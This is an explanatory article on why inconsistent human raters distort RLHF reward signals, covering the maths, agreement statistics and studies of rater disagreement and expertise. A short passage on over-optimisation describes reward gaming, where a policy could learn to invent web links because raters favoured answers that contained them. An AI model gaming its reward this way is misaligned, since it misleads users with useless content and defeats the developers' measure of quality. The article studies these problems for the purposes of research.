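# How differences among human raters make reward signals inconsistent

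## From human judgements to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people judge to be good. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. For a board game, the designer can set the reward at one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, and hand-written substitutes often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which programs collected intermediate points without reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points.

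RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a second model that learns people's preferences from their choices. This is appealing because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. The people who judge the answers, called raters, may be paid contractors, hired experts or ordinary chatbot users. They do not all judge alike, and their differences affect the reward.

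### One comparison, from rater to policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. That choice is a preference label, a record that one person judged one answer better than another. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

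Developers collect tens of thousands of such labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and a language model learned to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced to output a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. Finally, the model in training, known as the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with high scores. The reward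 model replaced the raters in this last step, so the policy's training depended on what the reward model had learned from them, including any mistakes.

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to prompt $x$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

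If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, with 2 points it is 88%, and with 3 points it is 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula, in practice by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$. If the current gap between the scores of A and B is 2, a label favouring A pushes the gap up with a gradient of size 0.12, while a label favouring B pushes it down with one of size 0.88, because it contradicts a confident prediction. Summed over all the labels, these gradients cancel when the predicted probability of A equals the share of labels favouring A. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, and the reward model can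 fit that pair independently of the others, the gap settles at $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

As Liu and colleagues spell out, the formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplied a label. A gap of 1 could mean that all 100 raters waver but find A slightly better, or that 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Training on labels from many raters as if one person had given them all is called pooling, and it can distort the reward as well as blur it. A common extension gives each rater a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the score gap: a rater with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ always picks the higher-scoring answer. This allows some raters to be more careful than others, but still assumes that they all judge by the same $r$. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on the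 labels without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

The policy update adds something of its own. Developers do not simply maximise the reward; they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength $\tau$. The policy that does best under this arrangement is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The odds of producing A rather than B are therefore the old odds times $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$. Take the gap of 1 from above and a model that used to give A and B equally often. With $\tau = 1$ it ends up preferring A in the same 73:27 proportion as the raters. With $\tau = 0.2$ it gives A more than 99% of the time. So a preference that over a quarter of the raters did not share can turn into almost invariable behaviour, with no fault anywhere in the procedure.

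The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that strays far enough will produce outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Beyond some point the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation. This happens through gaming, which is behaviour that raises the reward without raising the quality that the developer wanted it to measure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes rater preferences that could lead to gaming. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A policy that started inventing links would get extra reward for something useless to the user. This would not require any intention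 to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well.

### Who does the judging

The early groups of raters were small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for some 80% of Anthropic's data. By 2026 the work had spread to more kinds of people. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which is based on leaked documents, describes an OpenAI project in which people read and assess real conversations. Another OpenAI project had 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, with occupations from livestock farming to civil aviation, according to Digital Today, which cited a Business Insider report. These freelancers mostly write realistic tasks from their own trades, so the project is better evidence of the demand for expertise than of who compares answers. Ordinary users also act as raters when they choose between two side-by-side answers in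 ChatGPT or click a thumbs-up button in another product.

Human labels are also no longer the only source of reward. When an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a piece of code with tests, a program can mark it, and developers call the result a verifiable reward. In other cases, a language model compares the answers in place of a person. According to Lambert, developers fall back on preferences when there is no right answer. Human disagreement therefore probably matters more for the labels that remain, because automatic checkers handle the questions raters would have agreed on most easily, and raters are left to judge tone, tact and contested advice. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem if human judgements are still the standard for its verdicts.

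### What varies

Two raters can prefer different answers from the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of such disagreements from two datasets by cause. Some raters wanted more detail than others, and some accepted a refusal that others disliked. Other disagreements came from personal taste, or from an error that one rater missed or took less seriously.

The same rater can also give inconsistent judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research about this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. Other people have relevant considerations in mind but form a preference only when asked, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10%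 mortality rate" lead them to different choices. These findings may not fully apply to raters, because comparing two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on public policy. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

A rater can be consistent and still measure something other than what the developer meant. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, a third actionable. Each might give the same labels a month later, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. In its 2022 project, Anthropic deliberately let raters interpret helpfulness as they saw fit, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, more tightly checked dataset.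 OpenAI gave its raters detailed instructions, but they still had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone. OpenAI also had raters prioritize helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because these were what the researchers really cared about.

### Error and honest difference

Some of this variation is error. Random error, such as a misclick or a lapse in concentration, favours no particular kind of answer, and collecting more labels reduces its effect. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time and the majority of 25 about 98%. Systematic error favours a particular kind of answer, as when raters prefer answers with dead links, and adding raters only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. The distinction matters for gaming because a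 policy can exploit a consistent bias much more easily than unrelated mistakes.

Other variation reflects real differences among raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes it from error by the source of the disagreement. Inattention and unclear guidelines (the written instructions that tell raters what counts as a good answer) obscure a true label, and better procedures can remove them. When a task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, their disagreement is information about them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The second figure is less certain because someone had to decide which disagreements were mistakes, but it is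 still evidence against treating every minority label as an error.

Honest differences between raters can be quite regular. For example, one rater may always prefer brief answers, while another always wants to see the reasoning. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn a pattern that belongs to a person or a group, but not a misclick. Regularity alone does not show whether a rater has a bias or a taste. That depends on what the developer wanted the labels to measure, which the developer has not decided for many prompts.

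Disagreement among raters is close to pure random error under three conditions that Ghafouri and colleagues set out: the raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the rating screen does not bias them toward one answer. Many comparisons with an obvious winner plausibly meet these conditions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, though this figure compares two groups rather than members of the same team. Both figures make the raters look more consistent than they are, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about half of all comparisons.

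Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater picks the first answer half the time, they will both pick the first by chance on a quarter of the pairs and both pick the second on another quarter, so $p_e = 0.5$. Agreement of 73% then gives $\kappa = 0.23/0.5 = 0.46$, and 63% gives $0.13/0.5 = 0.26$. The first kappa is about 1.8 times the second, while the first raw figure is only about 1.2 times the second. Kappa also depends on how often the raters pick each answer. If both picked the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16.

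Neither statistic shows why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer and each rater independently identifies it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 73% agreement corresponds to raters who are right about 84% of the time. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other. Shared mistakes also raise agreement, since raters who are all misled by the same dead link agree perfectly on that item.

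## How often raters disagree, with each other and with themselves

The best-known agreement figures come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's early projects. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. OpenAI also hired a second group, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, to see how well the model suited people whose preferences it had not learned. This group's agreement rate was 77.3%. In an earlier project on text summaries, the rate among researchers was 73%. Neither screening nor professional knowledge visibly raised agreement, although the groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

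Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers "poor". They had selected crowdworkers from among the most prolific, mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations with the model were, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They measured agreement only after making this selection.

The lower figure comes from comparing two different groups, so it does not mean that Anthropic had worse raters. Other studies show how much such details matter.

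### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

The choice of raters alone can change the agreement rate by 20 points. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of raters with labels from an AI model on 209 pairs of answers. Highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of training matched the AI labels 64% of the time, and people hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. Raters could also call two answers equally good. If people use the three options equally often, they agree by chance a third of the time, so 64% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, the same as 73% agreement with two options.

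Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness alone and 66.5% on safety alone, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. To give an overall preference, each person has to weigh helpfulness against risk, and people can do this differently even if they see the same strengths and faults. The quality that raters agree on more also varies between studies. In *Athena* (2024), which tested AI agents that carry out tasks, three raters reached a kappa of 0.76 on safety but only 0.44 on helpfulness, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a shared definition of "helpful".

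The scoring rule can also make agreement look higher or lower. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported 62.7% agreement between raters who compared pairs of answers. They checked the majority verdict of three raters against a fourth, giving half a point when only one side had called the answers equal. About 31% of the verdicts were "equal", and the rest split fairly evenly between the two answers. With those proportions, people answering at random would score about 55% under this rule, so 62.7% is only about 8 points above chance.

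Some studies report the share of pairs on which any rater dissented, which rises with the number of raters even if the raters are no less accurate. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that raters make independent mistakes at a rate that leads any two of them to agree on 73% of pairs. At least one rater then dissents on 27% of pairs with two raters, just over 40% with three, 50% with four and 58% with five.

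### Disagreement in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025) examined individual raters' labels from two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, judging one significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

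A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. So HelpSteer2 had less disagreement overall but more strong disagreement, at least if a two-point gap in its scores means the same as a MultiPref rater calling an answer "significantly better".

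The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, which left about 10,000 of the 12,000. Measuring agreement on the published data alone would therefore overestimate how much the raters agreed.

The study also reports a weighted kappa, which treats some disagreements as worse than others. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one rater chose label $i$ and another chose label $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, then

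$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Weighted kappa measures agreement between raters and penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. On a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", labels one step apart count as 1 unit of disagreement and labels at opposite ends count as 16. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low, although they are not directly comparable with unweighted kappa.

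Several differences could explain the gap between the two datasets. MultiPref recruited 189 people through the research platform Prolific, who judged an average of 225 examples each. HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 US-based crowdworkers from the data company Scale AI, who judged an average of 75 each. The prompts and the form of the question also differed.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes.

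| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot-pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other acts the part | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
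| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A mathematical answer that relies on the wrong method | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets, the other lists "acceptable" ways | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One answer says a garbled sum is impossible to evaluate, the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps with a game about overthrowing the government, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
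| Two styles of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each column because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research had found that raters as a whole lean towards longer answers, but these cases show that individuals often want different amounts of detail. Disagreements over safety and refusal style appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. The mix of causes therefore depends partly on what users ask, and would probably be different in a dataset of medical or programming questions.

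The researchers concluded from this that most disagreements reflect individual taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. This is a serious problem for pooling labels, because reward models trained on them favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. But the evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence for the disagreement itself. With 100 pairs, a figure such as 38% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of 50 new cases from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was just under 0.6.

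"Error" in the table also covers only false statements and broken text in an answer, which one rater noticed and another missed or excused. The table has no category for raters who skimmed both answers or clicked the wrong button, because those mistakes can't be detected from the answers themselves. Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a plausible reason for a disagreement will often find one. Asking the same rater to compare the answers again is a more direct way to check for such mistakes.

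### The same rater, asked again

In most preference datasets, raters never see the same answer twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two in which they could look for near-repeats. In PRISM, people score answers to their own prompts on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find nearly identical prompts rated by the same person, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

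By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rate for individual raters was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so the researchers described inconsistency as routine rather than a fault of a few unreliable people. The 56% probably comes from a larger set of pairs, since an appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent.

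These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. Two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical answers. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons were between prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. The rates also depend on how large a gap counts as inconsistent. When the researchers required a gap of at least twice the rater's typical variation, using wider pools of pairs, the inconsistent share fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

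The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache scores of 89 and 15. These cases cannot show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The researchers also matched only the exchange itself and not the rest of the conversation, which might have affected the scores.

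The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four response types:

- **Non-attitudes** (25 cases) are scores from people who have no real preference but have to enter something. The greeting is the standard example.
- **Constructed preferences** (14 cases) are judgements that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
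- **Measurement artefacts** (4 cases) come from a failure in the rating process. A model repeated a user's question back word for word, and the same rater scored this a 1 and a 47. The higher score suggests that the rater had not read the answer.
- **Genuine preferences** (1 case) reflect what someone values, although they may not be fully settled. One rater gave an answer that agreed with a political statement a 63 and an 85.

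The researchers acknowledge that this classification required a lot of interpretation. They could not observe what raters were thinking, so they relied on features such as the kind of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They reasoned that nobody has grounds for a preference about a greeting. Their finding that all 18 conflicts over generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows partly from their criteria. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, which worry the researchers most. Erratic scores for greetings are strange, but they will probably average out over many raters.

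PluriHarms gives better evidence about serious subjects, because 100 people rated the same seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons for these three pairs, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The share was 5% for two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

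The averages for these pairs matter more for a reward signal than the individual swings. The two software questions had almost the same mean score, 48 and 49, because swings in opposite directions cancelled out. The two reactor requests had means of 80 and 65. Here the wording pushed people the same way, so collecting more ratings would not remove the difference. Alternatively, the requests may not have been quite equivalent, since one asked to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the other to maximise power output. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

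In the other four pairs, that researcher had decided which prompt was more harmful, and raters reversed the order by more than 15 points in 8% of comparisons. Some of these reversals could be reasonable. For example, the researcher expected a question about self-injury to seem less harmful when the user claimed to want to avoid the risks, but a suspicious rater might think the claim was a pretext.

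### Inconsistent raters and lenient verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes the verdict of a group. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they needed another measure. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated, for rater $a$ and theme $t$,

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}},$$

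with random sets of the same size as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on one theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. A ratio of about 1 means that the theme makes no difference.

Most raters had a ratio below 1. The half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers concluded that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient, which would make inconsistency a systematic error in safety data.

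Part of this link may come from how consistency is measured. Suppose a theme contains a mild, a moderate and a severe prompt. A strict rater who scores them 90, 95 and 100 has a small variance and looks consistent. Someone who scores them 20, 60 and 100 has a large variance and looks inconsistent, even if each rater would repeat their own scores exactly next month. The second rater may just distinguish more finely between degrees of harm. Strict raters also reach the top of the scale, which compresses their scores on the most harmful themes. Dividing by each rater's own random baseline corrects for a general habit of using a narrow range, but it doesn't separate unstable scoring from finer distinctions between prompts.

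The study's most quoted result has the same difficulty. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and counting the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that leaving out raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This filter removed the half of raters above the median, including many of the most lenient. Some prompts near the threshold were bound to flip, and the new verdicts are not necessarily better. An appendix lists 17 flips with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones. It is not clear how these counts produce 18.6%, which would require about 91 prompts if only the 17 flips are included, or about 150 if all 28 are.

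The researchers did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent raters, and they say the effect on reward models is still an open question. The result shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels when panels are small, but it gives little reason to treat the stricter half as correct.

Background information did not help to identify the inconsistent raters either. A statistical model covering 97 people in PluriHarms included age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, but none had more than a tiny association with the ratio. The variance between themes was more than four times the variance between raters. The model could have missed small effects in a group of this size, and it did not include how much raters knew about the subject or how long they spent on it.

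A larger analysis of harmful-language data points in a similar direction, although it examines the scores people give rather than how stable those scores are. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied four datasets and analysed two of them in full. In those two, the wording of the text had a clear overall effect on ratings, but no demographic trait or attitude did once the researchers allowed for individual differences between raters. Some traits mattered in combination with wording. For example, in one dataset, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. Screening raters by age would thus change some labels but not most of them. The patterns varied enough between datasets that Maurer and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

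### Scores against choices

A rater who scores one answer 5 and another 4 should presumably also prefer the first when comparing the two directly. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, with four people judging each item. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons.

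Ratings and rankings produced the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 14.2%. In the remaining 45%, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The usual summary, that the two methods contradict each other about 60% of the time, overstates the conflict because it counts these pairs as contradictions. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

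Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the question from ordinary differences between raters. The researchers also put both questions to an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on about 42,000 pairs. Even with the same judge, the two methods disagreed 58% of the time, though they reversed the preference on only 9% of pairs. Most of the disagreement again came from ties. The model gave a large share of the answers a 5 or a 6, so many pairs had equal scores even when it chose one answer in a direct comparison.

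Contradictions were more common where the answers were close in quality. Human raters scored the two answers 1.58 points apart on average when both methods produced the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when they produced opposite winners. The difference is modest, so closeness probably doesn't explain all the contradictions. In one example where raters explained their choices, those who compared the answers liked one for its density, while those who scored it alone marked it down for the same quality. A direct comparison can draw attention to features that seem unimportant, or even unwelcome, in an answer read by itself.

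Which system looked best also depended on whether raters compared answers directly or scored them individually. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human raters then judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. In direct comparisons, choosing with the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 points for the score-trained one. When raters scored the answers individually, that advantage disappeared, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

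MultiPref asked raters for direct comparisons, while HelpSteer2 asked for separate scores, which tend to produce more ties. Some of the difference between 39% and 24% may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from differences in the raters' opinions.

### Finding the cause, and who is right

*Beyond Consensus* divides the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the raters, and notes that they interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by background where a clear one would not. A disagreement rate combines all these effects in one number. The studies that provided evidence about causes changed one part of the process. *Safe RLHF* asked raters about helpfulness and safety separately, and agreement rose by five to seven points, which suggests that the single overall question had caused some of the disagreement.

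Knowing why raters disagree does not settle whose judgement to trust. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 answers, with about five assessments of each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the human average. The model was closer to the average than a typical worker was, but the average could itself be wrong. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers may have known too little about the subjects or spent too little time on each answer.

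## Differences in expertise

Suppose two answers give the dose of a common painkiller for a small child. One gives a wrong dose in a clear, confident paragraph. The other gives the right dose, asks for the child's weight and suggests checking the packet. A pharmacist would notice the wrong dose at once. A rater who doesn't know the dose and has no time to look it up can only choose by how fluent, confident, detailed and well laid out each answer is.

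Raters without the relevant knowledge may judge an answer by its clarity and detail, which is often reasonable because clear, detailed answers tend to be better. If two answers look equally good, these raters can only guess, which adds random error. But if the worse answer looks better, most of them will make the same mistake, because they rely on the same cues. Low expertise therefore produces both random and systematic error, and the balance between the two depends on the answers as much as on the rater.

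A rater's expertise also varies by subject. A pharmacist may be no better than other raters at judging code or a rental contract.

### The expertise problem

Simulations of learning from several people had at first ignored this last point. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, gave each simulated trainer one reliability level for the whole of a small Pac-Man game, and left it to later work to detect trainers who are unreliable only in certain situations. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let reliability vary with the comparison as well as the rater. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that rater $i$ prefers A to B is

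$$P_i(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(A,B)\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big).$$

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a rater with $\beta = 1$ on that pair chooses A 88% of the time, while a rater with $\beta = 0.2$ chooses A only 60% of the time. The same person could have $\beta = 1$ for a pair of recipes and $\beta = 0.2$ for a pair of contracts. The training algorithm receives the labels without the $\beta$ values. The "expertise problem" is to decide which comparisons to ask about, and whom to ask, so that the policy scores as high as possible on the true reward.

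To study this, Daniels-Koch and Freedman needed raters whose expertise they knew exactly, so they simulated four of them. The raters compared short clips of behaviour from two standard tasks, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. Each rater's reliability followed a bell curve around a speciality:

$$\beta_i(A,B) = e^{-\lVert b\,([g(A),\,g(B)] - c_i)\rVert^2}.$$

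Here $g$ describes a clip by the features over which expertise varies, $c_i$ is the centre of the rater's speciality, and $b$ sets how quickly reliability falls with distance from that centre. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but without it raters would become more reliable further from their speciality. The researchers spaced the specialities evenly and made them wide enough that, for any two similar clips, at least one rater was reliable enough to train a nearly optimal policy. No rater was reliable on a pair of clips from two different specialities.

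They then tested PEBBLE, a leading RLHF algorithm of the time, which pools all labels. In the basic version, a randomly chosen rater judged each pair, while in the others the rater with the highest $\beta$ for that pair judged it. They also varied whether the algorithm picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, pairs with similar clips, or pairs chosen by a combination of both criteria.

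| Who judged the pair | Which pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random rater | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert rater | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert rater | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert rater | Combination | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

These are the average final rewards over five runs, with their standard deviations. When pairs were picked the same way, random assignment reduced the reward by 71% in the walking task and 48% in pole balancing. The loss in walking is convincing, but the loss in pole balancing is less certain because individual runs varied by about as much as the difference between the two averages, and five runs is a small sample. The choice of pairs mattered much less for walking. In pole balancing, using only similar clips lowered the reward, perhaps because a reward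 model can learn little from two nearly identical clips.

The better results also depended on knowing each rater's $\beta$ for each question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can measure this directly in real people, so the gap is closer to what developers would gain from perfect knowledge of expertise than to what they could gain from a practical method of choosing raters.

This formula has a more basic limitation for language models. A low $\beta$ weakens a rater's preference for the better answer but never reverses it. Under this formula, with enough labels on a pair, the majority will favour the right answer even if every rater is a novice, and the answer that confidently gives the wrong dose could win only by chance.

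### How confident wording hides errors

In the first experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers looked for ten types of error in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the source material in the request lowered it much less.

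This is probably partly because a rater can recognise a refusal at a glance but may have to look up several claims to find a factual error. The crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals than about facts, with scores of 0.94 and 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The comparison counted only the errors that crowdworkers had found.

The researchers also included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms and a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong question. Their low opinion of the answer as a whole apparently affected how they judged its accuracy.

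A second experiment varied the tone by giving several language models a hidden instruction to respond cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the models' texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 texts for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive texts.

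Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. So the crowdworkers got the comparison backwards, and low reliability in the formula above would not produce that reversal.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in texts with more complex language, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity. The crowdworkers therefore missed a real difference in accuracy, in addition to being misled by a cue.

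These results have two limitations. Cautious instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, although including them did not change the conclusions much. More importantly, the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew the hypothesis and may have done better because they took more time and care rather than because they had specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary raters overlook, but not whether they overlook it because they lack knowledge or because they make too little effort.

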